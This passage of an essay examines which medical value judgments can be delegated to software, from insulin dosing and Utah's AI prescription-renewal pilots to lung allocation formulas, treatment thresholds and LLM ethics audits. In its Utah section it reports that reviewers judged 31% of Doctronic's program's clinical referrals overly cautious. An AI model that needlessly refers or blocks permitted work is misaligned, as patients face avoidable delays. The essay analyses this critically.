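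This distinction differs from Liu and Liu's, which depends on whether someone authorises each action. An insulin pump acts hundreds of times a day without case-by-case authorisation, but it doesn't choose the aim of treatment. A chatbot that only gives advice never acts this way, though its advice may persuade a patient to adopt a different aim.

### Insulin pumps and eye screening

In automated insulin delivery, a sensor measures glucose every few minutes and a program uses the readings to control an insulin pump. Nobody approves each adjustment, because doing so would be impractical. But choosing the glucose target involves a value conflict. Lower glucose reduces long-term damage to the eyes and kidneys, but aiming lower can make a dangerous drop more likely, and someone who lives alone may reasonably prefer a slightly higher target. She and her doctor choose the target within the limits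 of the device, and the program then works towards it.

The evidence for software that adjusts insulin doses is fairly good. Bemporad, De Domenico and Pozzilli (2026), in *Algor‐Ethics in Diabetes Care*, describe randomised trials in hospital patients with type 2 diabetes in which such software was "noninferior" to expert endocrinologists, meaning not worse by more than a margin the researchers had set in advance. Outside hospital, d-Nav, which adjusts doses automatically, controlled glucose better than standard care. Many of the tools they review only recommend doses, which clinicians can override. Results from those tools are better evidence of the quality of the doses than of the safety of removing the doctor.

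Diabetes can damage the retina before the patient notices, so clinics screen for early signs by photographing the back of the eye. US regulators have approved programs that read these photographs in primary care and issue a result without a doctor looking at them. Bemporad and colleagues report that such programs often exceed 85% in both sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes they detect) and specificity (the share of healthy eyes they clear).

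Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have disease that needs a specialist. If the program's sensitivity and specificity are both 85%, it finds 85 of them, misses 15 and refers 135 people who don't need one. If the patients would otherwise not have been screened, all 100 cases would have gone undetected.

Bemporad and colleagues still want a clinician to validate results before anyone acts on them. For positive results this mostly happens anyway, because the specialist examines the eye. The 15 missed patients are among the 780 whom the program cleared, and to find them a doctor would have to read all 780 sets of photographs. That is most of the work the program was supposed to save, so full human review would give up much of the benefit, at least where doctors are scarce.

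### Prescription renewal in Utah

Renewing a prescription looks like a similar task, since a doctor has already chosen the drug and the dose. Utah has three pilots of this kind, run by Doctronic, August AI and Legion Health. Legion Health's pilot handles only psychiatric maintenance drugs such as antidepressants. State and federal laws technically don't let AI programs handle prescriptions, but Utah officials waived the requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Other states may follow, since Arizona and Texas already had programmes for testing AI in regulated industries when Utah announced its first pilot in January, and Wyoming was preparing one, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription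 Medication Renewals*.

The rules against controlled substances and changes of treatment apply to all three pilots. Under the terms in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, patients may also have only a few refills before they must see a clinician, and every prescription carries a licensed physician's name. Doctronic dropped the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from its list after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about drugs of that type. Legion's program must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if the patient asks for one, according to the office.

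Fierce Healthcare describes Doctronic's results for the first five months, when physicians still reviewed every request. The program recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. If the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The program referred the other 28% of requests to people, and reviewers called 31% of its clinical referrals overly cautious.

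These figures are encouraging but weak. The sample was small, the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the test was generous because a case counted as a success if either of two doctors approved it. Legion must reach more than 98% agreement over its first 250 requests before it can move on, and neither of Doctronic's figures would meet that standard. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents but also had no robust evidence of benefits.

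A high rate of agreement with doctors also can't show that a program is better than they are, because a program judged against their opinion can at most match it. To show that, Utah would have to find that the program's users miss fewer doses or have fewer complications than similar patients who renew their prescriptions in the usual way. The state plans to measure outcomes in later phases.

The overly cautious referrals raise a different problem. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would spare some patients a delay but probably let through a few more renewals that a doctor would have stopped. Somebody has to decide how many avoided delays are worth one such renewal, and more data about the program won't settle that. Utah at least requires the state and the relevant regulator to approve the safety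 benchmarks, so the company can't set them alone.

### Who gets the lungs

Organ allocation is a hard case for the view that the person who will live with the outcome should settle value conflicts. When two patients need the same lungs, the decision affects both, and each has reason to weight the allocation criteria in her own favour. Neither can have the authority to set the weights, so a public body sets them for everyone.

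In the United States that body is the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which has ranked lung transplant candidates by a score out of 100 since 2023. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, gives the score's current weights in its *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score*, and OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the earlier ones.

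| What earns points | Maximum until May 2026 | Maximum now |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to die within a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Likely to live longer in the five years after one | 25 | 23.61 |
| Under 18 when joining the list | 20 | 18.89 |
| Has donated an organ | 5 | 4.72 |
| Blood type that fits fewer donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies that rule out many donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height that fits fewer donors | 5 | 4.72 |
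| Hospital close to the donor | 10 | 15 |

For each row, the program rates the patient from 0 to 100% and multiplies the rating by the row's maximum. It then adds up the results, and the patient with the highest total gets the first offer. Statistical models supply the survival forecasts, but people chose how much each forecast counts. Every patient who joined the list before turning 18 gets the full 18.89 points because the policy's makers decided that children should come early in the queue.

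The ratings also contain value judgments, as HRSA's guide acknowledges. For a patient aged 12 or over who can expect to live *d* days of the next year without a transplant, the urgency points are

$$23.6111 \times \frac{25^{\,1-d/365}-1}{24}$$

This curve is steepest for the sickest patients. Someone with 10 expected days gets about 5.2 points more than someone with 40, but someone with 310 gets about 0.4 more than someone with 340. A straight line would have given both thirty-day differences the same number of points. The network wanted to magnify differences among people who may not survive until another offer.

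A formula like this can apply a value judgment that people have debated openly. According to Valapour and colleagues, the network ran several rounds of analysis that inferred priorities from people's choices. The results suggested a weight of 20% for "patient access", which covers children and previous donors, but the network adopted 25%. Organ Donation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021) shows that during the 2021 consultation, anyone could change the weights in an online tool and see how the ranking changed. The program then only has to do the arithmetic, and it treats patients the same way whether or not the surgeon knows them.

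The new score also seems to have worked, at least by one measure. OR Manager's *Lung transplant waitlist deaths drop under new composite allocation system* (2025) describes a Columbia University study of 24,368 patients, in which a smaller share died or left the list under the new score. The study compared different periods, so it can't rule out other causes. It also can't show that the weights were fair to patients further down the list.

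The latest weights have been debated less than the first ones. In November 2025 the network's board approved giving distance more weight as an emergency measure. Organisations that distribute organs had increasingly been offering lungs out of order, and the board wanted to make the ranking easier to follow by reducing travel. The board allowed up to six months after the change took effect to seek public comment, and the change lapses after twelve months unless the board adopts it.

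The change can reverse which patient comes first. Suppose two women differ only in how urgently they need a transplant and how far their hospitals are from the donor. The first can expect to live 100 days of the next year without a transplant, and her hospital is 800 nautical miles away. The second can expect to live 200 days, and her hospital is 40 miles away. On urgency and distance together, the old score put the first woman ahead by 17.43 points to 13.41, while the new score puts the second ahead by 17.99 to 15.95. Raising the maximum points for distance from 10 to 15 would not have reversed the order without another change the board made, to the scale that converts miles into points. A hospital 1,000 miles away now gets a quarter of the points for distance, compared with about 72% before. The headline weights don't show this second change, but the network publishes the whole formula,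 so a patients' group can calculate the effect and object.

Lazarus (2026), a physician, argues in *AI in organ transplantation should assist, not decide* that organ allocation must stay accountable to people. The lung score is compatible with that, since a board chose the weights and can change them, and hospitals can ask a review board for an exception if the formula misjudges a patient. So lung allocation shows that people other than the patient may settle some value conflicts in advance and let a program apply the answer, but it doesn't support letting a program choose the weights. A patient at the top of the list can still refuse the lungs, because the score doesn't measure whether a transplant is worth it to her.

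### When the agreed task stops fitting

A new value conflict can arise during a task that seemed settled. Suppose a man asks to renew a blood-pressure drug and mentions that it makes him too tired to play with his grandchildren. He now has to choose between a lower risk of stroke and more energy, and his doctor might suggest another drug or a smaller dose. A program that screens only for dangerous side effects will renew the prescription. The rules for handing over to a person cover the conflicts that somebody foresaw, such as pregnancy in Legion's pilot. The right to ask for a human helps with the rest only if the patient realises there is something to discuss.

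People can also stop wanting a goal they once chose. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, arguing that every refill requires a fresh assessment and that patients might otherwise spend months or years on outdated treatment. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the pilot was a controlled test in which a physician still reviewed every refill. This reply addresses the concern for the first phase but not for later phases, when physicians would review renewals after they were issued.

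In its own memo, the state concedes part of the Board's point. Changes over time matter most in long-term illness, but Doctronic can rely on pharmacy records of filled prescriptions, which don't show how the patient's kidneys are doing. The memo recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full records or speak to a clinician, without requiring either. A doctor who approves refills from a queue can miss the same changes, so compulsory visits after a few refills are probably a better remedy than having a tired doctor approve each one.

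The third worry is that success in one task will lead people to hand over others. Utah started in January 2026 with renewals alone. By October it had approved a program from Nolla Health that diagnoses mild acne and prescribes creams. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the newest pilots could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review. The state expanded beyond renewals before the first pilot, Doctronic's, had succeeded, as it was still in its first phase seven months after it began.

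Each new pilot starts under close supervision. Two physicians must approve every acne prescription at first, and Nolla can apply for lighter review only after at least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases, with no missed exclusions. Utah says it is less willing to test a use as the possible harm grows and becomes harder to undo, although "nothing is excluded forever". That is a sensible rule about risk, but it doesn't address whether the program would be choosing the aim of treatment. For example, the choice between clearer skin and less irritation is low-risk, but it still belongs to the patient.

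### What this view allows in the dialysis case

If the woman chooses dialysis, a program could book her sessions, renew her blood-pressure drugs and adjust how much fluid the machine removes, within limits her doctor has set. If she chooses care at home, it could reorder her medicines and send a nurse when her symptoms pass an agreed point. In either case she has accepted the aim, and someone can check whether the program is achieving it.

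The program could even choose the treatment if the patient gave it a precise enough instruction. If she asked for as many days free of treatment as possible, the program would narrowly pick dialysis, given the figures assumed for her case. But it would pick care at home if it also counted the exhaustion after each session. She probably hadn't thought about that when she gave the instruction, so the program ought to ask her, and by answering she would more or less make the decision herself.

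Without an instruction from her, the argument from performance fails. A program might predict perfectly how she would spend every remaining day, but it couldn't be better than her doctor at choosing between the two futures until somebody had said what counts as better. A supporter could reply that a program might also be better at choosing aims. That claim would need an independent way to tell good aims from bad ones, and no trial of insulin doses or eye photographs provides it.

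Once the infection has left the patient confused, her daughter must work out which aim her mother would have chosen before a program could take over any tasks. If two patients needed the centre's last place, a published rule could determine who is offered it, but the daughter would still have to decide whether her mother would have accepted.

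## Whether a system can supply facts without also supplying values

All four positions assume that a system can supply facts for a decision and leave the judgment about what matters to someone else. *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* calls the purest version of this idea the "ordinary evidence model", in which a program's output is evidence, like a blood test result. Under this model, developers have to make the program accurate, and doctors make the ethical judgments when they use it.

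Dividing the work so that a system supplies facts and people supply values fails if the system's output already contains a judgment about what matters. Developers build in such judgments, called embedded values, when they choose what the system predicts, which labels it learns from, where its thresholds lie and how it ranks the options. Embedded values are easiest to see in thresholds, because a short formula shows exactly where the value judgment enters.

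### When a disease is likely enough to treat

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it, and when another test is worth its risks. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the simplest case, in which the doctor has no more tests to order. There are four possible results, and each has a utility, a number that stands for how good or bad it is:

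| | She has the disease | She doesn't have it |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treats her | *U*₁ | *U*₂ |
| The doctor doesn't treat her | *U*₃ | *U*₄ |

If *p* is the probability that she has the disease, treating her is better on average when

$$p\,U_1+(1-p)\,U_2 \;>\; p\,U_3+(1-p)\,U_4$$

Collecting the terms gives

$$p\,(U_1-U_3) \;>\; (1-p)\,(U_4-U_2)$$

The bracket on the left is *B*, the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease. The bracket on the right is *H*, the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. So the doctor should treat when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means when

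$$p \;>\; \frac{H}{H+B}$$

If *B* is 9 and *H* is 1, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. For a second patient who counts the harm three times as heavily, *H* is 3 and the threshold is 3/12, or 25%.

Suppose a program estimates that each patient has a 15% chance of having the disease. For the first, the expected benefit of treatment is 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 and the expected harm is 0.85 × 1 = 0.85, so she should have it. For the second, the expected harm is 0.85 × 3 = 2.55, so she shouldn't. If the program displays "15%", a doctor can advise them differently. If it only displays an alert when the chance is above 10%, both patients get the same advice, and whoever chose that threshold has decided for the second patient how much weight to give the harm.

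The 25% figure assumes that the second patient's attitude changes only *H*. Djulbegovic and colleagues let a patient's own weight for harm affect *B* as well, because people with the disease also get side effects. In the example, tripling the harm would cut *B* from 9 to 7 and raise the threshold to 30%.

Many hospital scores predict an event, such as a blood clot, rather than the presence of a disease. Djulbegovic and colleagues give a different formula for these, since the usual one would count the event twice, once in the probability and once in the utilities. The patient should have the treatment if her risk without it exceeds

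$$\frac{w \times h}{r}$$

where *h* is the chance that the treatment does serious harm, *r* is the share of events it prevents, and *w* is how bad she thinks the harm is compared with the event. Take an invented drug that prevents 80% of clots and causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients. Someone who thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot should take it if her risk of a clot is above 2.5%. Someone who thinks a bleed is three times as bad should wait until her risk is above 7.5%.

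People often don't decide by comparing expected utilities, which may be one reason few doctors use these formulas. Some people care more about avoiding a choice they would regret. But a patient who decides that way will still accept treatment at some probabilities and refuse it at others, and a fixed alert doesn't account for her cut-off either.

### What a month on dialysis is worth

Ranking treatments by survival also hides a value judgment. Analysts often compare treatments by multiplying time by a quality weight, which is 1 for full health and 0 for a state as bad as death. In the dialysis case, suppose the forecast is slightly worse than before, at 24 months with dialysis and 10 months without it, and the woman gives her months at home a weight of 0.8.

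Care without dialysis is then worth 10 × 0.8 = 8 months in full health, and dialysis is worth 24 × *q*, where *q* is the weight she gives a month on it. The two are equal when *q* is one third, and dialysis is worth more when *q* is higher. For example, dialysis is worth 12 months if she sets *q* at a half, but 6 if she sets it at a quarter.

A program that ranks options by survival puts dialysis first, with 24 months against 10 at home, and doesn't show its user the one-third figure. This ranking gives the same result as counting a month on dialysis and a month at home equally, though it may look neutral because nobody entered a quality weight.

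The tie point is much closer to a fact. It follows from the forecast and the weight she gave her months at home, and if she could expect 12 months without dialysis, the tie point would move to 0.4. It also makes her task easier, because she doesn't need to put an exact number on life with dialysis, only to say whether a month of it is worth more or less to her than about ten days in full health.

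A program could instead use somebody else's weights. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes a common way to measure them, the time trade-off, which asks how much time in good health a person would accept in place of a longer time in worse health. Because asking every patient is slow, analysts often use averages from surveys of the public, which may not fit the patient. For dialysis in particular, weights from a healthy public may be too low, because the healthy people in Riis's study expected dialysis patients to be much less happy than they were.

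Even with the woman's own weights, the calculation treats every month as interchangeable. But if her first great-grandchild were due in 14 months, she might put up with nearly anything to be there.

### Watson for Oncology

The best-known argument about hidden values concerns Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that ranked cancer treatments. After a doctor checked the details it had taken from the patient's record, the program sorted the treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended). In *Computer knows best?*, Rosalind McDougall (2019) objected that the ranking reflected one aim, a longer life, which the patient hadn't chosen and might not notice. McDougall feared that fixed and covert values in software would bring back paternalism.

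The program ranked treatments by disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer returning. A treatment can delay a cancer's return without prolonging the patient's life, so even choosing between two measures of survival involves a value judgment. The ranking also depended on whose opinions the program had learned from. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* (Zhang and Zhang, 2023) reports that IBM trained the program on hypothetical patients, with recommendations from a few experts in each type of cancer.

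McDougall argues that the patient's values should shape the order of the list from the start. If she and the doctor discuss them only once they have the list, her values are just a reaction to an order that somebody else's priorities produced. McDougall therefore proposes "value-flexible" design, in which the system ranks the options differently for patients who want different things. METHAD's slider between a longer life and a better one is a crude example. In the dialysis case, a value-flexible program would need input on whether the woman falls above or below one third before it ranked anything.

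Hatherley (2023), in *Data over dialogue*, finds the same problem in DreaMed Advisor Pro, which recommends insulin doses. With an insulin pump, the patient and her doctor choose the glucose target. Hatherley worries that the recommended dose is already set to reach the glucose level that best prevents or delays long-term damage, when the patient might prefer a higher level.

Hatherley nevertheless doubts that value-flexible systems are the answer. As with preference predictors, old data may misrepresent patients who have changed their minds. Patients may also come to trust the program's account of their values over their own, and doctors may rely on that account instead of talking to them. Hatherley would rather have doctors explain the embedded values to patients and hold back the program's recommendation until late in the conversation.

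These are good objections to programs that infer a patient's values from her records or social media, but they are much weaker against a program that asks her, particularly if she can change her answer and see how the ranking changes. Hatherley's alternative also has a practical weakness, because a doctor can explain the values in a program only if its developers have identified them.

In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci thinks McDougall underestimates the technology, because a program that can handle huge amounts of data should be better able than an overworked oncologist to account for differences between patients. But Di Nucci ends by worrying that including a patient's values in the calculation could make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical.

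If dialysis drops to second place in a system's ranking of treatments, the doctor needs to know whether the forecast changed or the patient changed the weight given to each outcome. But leaving out the patient's preferences wouldn't make the ranking purely medical, since ranking by survival already depends on a view of what medicine is for. A better solution is to show the forecasts separately from the weights, so that the doctor can check the forecasts and the patient can correct the weights.

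Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest a way to test who is right. Researchers who study patient decision aids measure "value-congruence", roughly whether people end up with the treatment that fits their values, and could do the same for a system like Watson. This would work well for patients with clear priorities, but less well for the woman in the dialysis case, who wants both a longer life and her days at home, because either choice would fit something she has said.

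### Moving the ethics to the developers

Even a value-flexible system has designers, so the worry remains that deliberation will move from the ward to the design team. *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* gives the example of a program tuned to catch disease early or in unclear cases. Such a program will raise many false alarms, and doctors may have no way to correct for this on the ward. Its designers have decided for all patients whether a doubtful sign justifies a biopsy, a question doctors would once have asked about each patient.

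The article proposes that doctors, ethicists and designers work together, with doctors helping to set the balance between false alarms and missed cases. That would probably produce more sensible thresholds, because doctors see what a false alarm leads to, but it still leaves out the patient. A 10% threshold chosen by excellent doctors would be just as wrong for the woman whose own threshold is 25%.

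With language models, the designers' choice is harder even to find, because there may be no threshold or ranking rule to inspect. Yu and colleagues point out that people hired to write and rank sample answers shape a model's behaviour, and that OpenAI used only about 40 of them for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Whoever writes the model's instructions can then change the values again. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the case of a short 14-year-old boy with no clear hormone deficiency, and told it to consider growth hormone from the viewpoint of his doctor, his insurer or his parents. The assessments differed, although the boy's medical details were the same. A hospital or insurer could write such instructions without telling the patient.

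### Doctors and guidelines have values too

Di Nucci complains that critics often notice a problem only once a machine has it. Doctors have always framed choices, and patients have always had to react to options a doctor had already put in order. Guidelines also frame choices. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that many guidelines for people who have had a blood clot call a five-year risk of another one "high" if it exceeds 30%, and that it isn't clear how the cut-off was calculated.

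In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) directly compared doctors' values with those of language models by giving 50 dilemmas to 25 US physicians and 12 models. Each dilemma offered two medically reasonable options that favoured different principles among the four. The physicians disagreed a great deal, with no more than 70% choosing the same option in 24 of the 50 cases. The models answered each case ten times and mostly gave the same answer every time, even where the physicians split.

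The researchers then estimated from these choices how much weight each model gave to each principle. Eight of the 12 models were no further from the physicians' pooled priorities than individual physicians typically were. The other four gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. These percentages are uncertain because when other physicians relabelled which principles each option served, the full ranking of principles stayed the same for only two of the 12 models. The same models did remain closest to and furthest from the physicians. The sample of physicians was also small and came mainly from academic hospitals.

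So most of these models resembled a doctor with firm opinions, which supports Di Nucci up to a point. But they differ from a doctor in scale. A patient who dislikes her doctor's priorities can ask for a second opinion, and the next doctor may well disagree. If every clinic in a region uses the same model, its priorities will influence the second opinion too. Chandak and colleagues observe that the variety among models does little for patients who only ever encounter one.

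It might help if models adjusted their advice to a patient's stated preferences. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested this in a small pilot with four models and two cases. The models rated how aggressive their recommended treatment was, from 1 to 5. With no preferences stated, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2. When Basu added patient preferences, such as valuing quality of life over its length, all four models acknowledged them every time, but their ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average.

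Nobody knows how far the ratings should have moved, since some chest pain needs urgent attention however cautious the patient is. The models also rated their own recommendations, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Still, the study is a good reason not to take the phrase "given your wish to avoid burdensome treatment" as proof that the wish affected the recommendation.

Di Nucci's other main reply is that advising is different from deciding, because the doctor and patient can depart from the advice a program like Watson supplies. That is true, but how easily they can do so depends on what they see. A doctor who sees a 15% risk can compare it with what the patient has told her, but from an alert alone she learns only that the risk is above some threshold, and she may not know where the threshold is or why it was set there.

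### Which outputs can be nearly value-free

The kidney-function estimate that probably started the conversation about dialysis is a good test of some people's view that separating facts from values is pointless because values enter everywhere. Laboratories calculate the estimate from a blood test with a simple equation, and until 2021 guidelines recommended adjusting the result according to whether the patient was Black. Yu and colleagues explain that the adjustment brought the estimate closer to direct measurements of kidney function. Hospitals objected that the adjustment treated race as biology and could delay Black patients' access to transplants. A national task force eventually recommended a new equation without race, to balance accuracy with fairness.

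Values influenced the choice of equation, but anyone can still compare either version with direct measurements to see how large its errors are and for whom. The result doesn't depend on whether a patient wants a longer life or a more comfortable one. People who disagree about what she should do can therefore all use the estimate, which makes it nearly value-free in the sense that matters here.

A prediction no longer supplies only facts if its label doesn't match what it predicts. Zhang and Zhang describe a program that was meant to estimate how much care patients needed but had learned to predict what their care cost. Less money had been spent on Black patients, so the program treated them as healthier than they were. The same figure would have been acceptable as a forecast of spending. Labels such as "need", "benefit" and "suitable" deserve particular suspicion because a developer has to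 decide what they mean before a program can predict them. *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly notes that the measures used in trials of medical algorithms often represent patients' benefit poorly.

| Output | Value judgment that remains | Nearly value-free? |
|---|---|---|
| An estimate of kidney function | Which errors are tolerable, and for whom | Yes, if its users know the errors |
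| The probability of a named event by a named date | Which events are worth forecasting | Yes |
| The point at which two options tie | Whether time and quality capture what she cares about | Nearly, if she supplies the other weights |
| An alert or a label such as "high risk" | How many false alarms are worth one missed case | No |
| A score for "need" or "benefit" | What counts as need or benefit | No |
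| A ranking or a recommended treatment | What makes one outcome better than another | No, though the values can be hers |

Accurate forecasts can still mislead if they cover only some of what matters. A screen that showed the woman her expected survival with each option, correctly and with no ranking, would push her towards dialysis if it left out the days she would spend at the centre. She needs both forecasts, and may also need one that no developer thought of, such as whether she will still be well enough to cook for her daughter on Sundays.

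## Whether ethical dilemmas have answers that a machine could get right

A clinic can justify using a program that reads eye photographs by showing how often it is right. A program that advised on whether the 82-year-old should start dialysis would deserve the same trust if such questions had correct answers and it found them more often than people do. If both options are defensible, there is no single correct answer for the program to find, and somebody has to choose between them.

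Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, discusses a legal version of the first possibility, the "Better Decision Argument". According to this argument, people have a right to a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it, but not to a human one. The argument works for medical dilemmas only if one decision can be better than another regardless of who is choosing.

### What makes a choice hard

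Suppose the mother still has capacity. She accepts the forecasts and has talked them over for weeks with her daughter and her doctor, but neither option seems better to her.

One explanation is that one option really is better, but so many things bear on the choice that she can't work out which. Ronald Dworkin took a similar view of law. He imagined a judge called Hercules, whose unlimited time and skill let him find the right answer in hard cases. This view is the most favourable to machines, since a program can keep track of far more considerations than a tired family can. But even if a right answer exists, nobody can look it up afterwards to check the program, so the view gives us more reason to hope that machine advice could be right than to rely on it.

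The philosopher Joseph Raz thought that some options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes his example of a person who could have an equally successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. But if they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary would make the legal career better, and it may not. Other philosophers, according to the same entry, use "incommensurable" more loosely, for things that have no common unit. In that sense, oatmeal and cereal can be incommensurable even if oatmeal is clearly better, because nobody can say by how much.

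In *Hard Choices* (2017), Ruth Chang argues that such options can still be compared. They are "on a par", which is a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. Her "small improvement argument" would go like this in the dialysis case:

1. The mother judges that neither dialysis nor care at home is better for her.
2. The centre offers her a quicker ride home, which makes dialysis somewhat better than it was.
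3. She still judges that the improved dialysis is no better than care at home.
4. If the original options had been equal, the improvement would have put dialysis ahead. So they were not equal, and none of the three usual relations held between them.

If the options are on a par, the mother may be sure that dialysis is better if a month on it is worth more than half a healthy month, sure that it is worse if a month on it is worth less than a quarter, and have no answer in between. A program that multiplies months by quality weights can't represent this range, because it has a tie only at one third of a healthy month, and the slightest change would break it. The program could still help her find where the range begins and ends.

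Someone who believes in a single right answer will say that the chooser can't see which option is better, and that a quicker ride is too small a change to reveal it. Chang replies that on some questions the chooser's own judgment is final. A person eating pie and sorbet is the best judge of whether either tastes better to her right now, yet she may find neither tastier, even after someone adds cream to the pie. Chang's medical example is a choice between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headache.

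The choice between desserts is a better example than the choice between pains, because someone who has tasted both desserts has all the evidence, while a patient choosing in advance may have felt neither pain. The healthy people in Riis's study misjudged life on dialysis, so part of the mother's difficulty is probably ignorance, which a good forecast could reduce. Chang agrees that people facing hard choices are usually ignorant of something, but denies that ignorance is always what makes the choice hard.

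### Commitment and the machine that stops

On Chang's view, when the mother's reasons run out, she can commit herself to one option rather than pick at random. She might put herself behind time at home with her daughter, for instance, and this commitment gives her a reason she didn't have before. Care at home can then be the right choice for her partly because she has committed to it. A program couldn't have found that answer beforehand, because it didn't exist yet. Chang gives commitment this power only where the other reasons have run out, so nobody could make a pointless operation right by committing to it.

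In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang applies this to machines. Chang thinks a coin flip is never a permissible way to settle a choice between options on a par, whereas nothing about the options themselves rules one out in cases of uncertainty, vagueness or options that can't be compared. A machine that makes choices for people should therefore recognise hard choices and get a person's input before proceeding. The argument doesn't rule out delegation, and Chang considers it too late to restrict machines to giving advice, since banks' algorithms have decided for years who qualifies for a mortgage.

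*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) disputes the ban on coin flips and argues that arbitrary picking is sometimes fine. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects on practical grounds that a system facing incommensurable values has to weight them implicitly, break ties arbitrarily or refer every decision to a person, and that referring every decision doesn't scale. This is a serious problem for software that makes millions of decisions with nobody present, but it matters less in the dialysis case, where the patient and her doctor are already in the room.

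Language models seem to make hard choices even when they aren't told to. Chandak and colleagues retested ten models on their 50 dilemmas without the instruction to choose, and about 99% of the answers still recommended one of the two options. The prompt told each model that it was an experienced physician advising a patient, which invites a recommendation, so models might do better if told they could decline.

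### The zone of parental discretion

Paediatric ethics has a more practical way to handle choices with several acceptable answers. The Australian ethicist Lynn Gillam describes a "zone of parental discretion", within which parents may decide for their child even if their choice isn't the best one, as long as it wouldn't harm the child. Doctors may challenge a choice that would.

The zone of parental discretion doesn't depend on any theory of hard choices. Even if one option is best and a program has correctly identified it, parents may choose another option within the zone. An adult with capacity has even more freedom, because she may refuse treatment that would clearly benefit her.

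Extremely premature birth is a typical case. *Ethical challenges and moral conflicts in periviability prenatal counseling*, a 2026 review, found that clinicians in the same hospital often had different priorities. Some concentrated on the prognosis and others on the baby's suffering, the mother or the family's relationships, so parents heard conflicting messages. The review suggests that these conversations may lack standard goals partly because families' values differ so much. A program that gave all parents the same recommendation would end the conflicting messages, but it would also make a decision that doctors leave to parents.

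| If this is true of the choice | A program could | People would still have to |
|---|---|---|
| One option is better but hard to identify | Find it, perhaps more often than people do | Decide whether to trust an answer they can't check |
| The options are incommensurable | Rule out any option that is worse than another | Pick from those that remain |
| The options are on a par | Recognise this and stop | Commit to one |
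| It falls within a zone of discretion | Warn when an option would do serious harm | Set the limit on harm, and choose within it |

The third row applies better to the mother than to the people around her. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) points out that Chang developed the idea of parity for a single chooser, and that the weighing becomes political when several people have different interests and unequal power. If the daughter commits to dialysis and the doctor commits to care at home, their commitments can't settle what is right for the mother.

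Parity is also a problem for preference predictors. If the mother's values left the choice open, what she "would have chosen" depends on a commitment she never made. A program might still predict her choice correctly, perhaps from her habits, but its prediction wouldn't follow from her values.

### Questions that a rule settles

Laws or professional rules answer many questions in medical ethics. In *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) wrote 986 questions from 168 articles of Chinese regulations on reproductive ethics and put them to eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.7. They judged the models unreliable and unsafe for giving such counselling on their own. A model's answer to such a question can be clearly right or wrong, but only about what one country's rules require.

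A multiple-choice ethics test also requires its writers to be certain of the right answers, and they may not be. In *CardioBench* (2026), a set of tests on heart care, models averaged 17.34% on ethics questions with five options each. Random guessing would have scored 20%, and only Grok 4.3 scored slightly higher. The researchers can't tell whether the models reasoned badly or the test was faulty. A scrambled answer key would produce roughly the same scores, so they aren't evidence about the models until someone checks the key.

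### The October 2026 audit

In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by setting no correct answers. They wrote 60 dilemmas, 20 about clinical practice and the rest about technology, research or public health. Each case consisted of a situation and a yes-or-no question about whether to take a certain action. Five models each answered every question three times.

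DeepSeek-R1 approved the action in 44.4% of its answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 42.4%, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 38.9% each, and Llama-3-8B in 16.7%. Only Llama, the oldest and smallest of the five, clearly differed from the others.

Two models can approve equally often and still disagree about particular cases, so the researchers also compared the models case by case. On average, a pair of models gave the same answer 79.0% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by luck. About 37% of the answers were yes, and two models that said yes at random 37% of the time would agree in about 0.37² + 0.63² = 53% of cases. A measure called Fleiss' kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

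$$\kappa=\frac{0.79-0.53}{1-0.53}\approx 0.55$$

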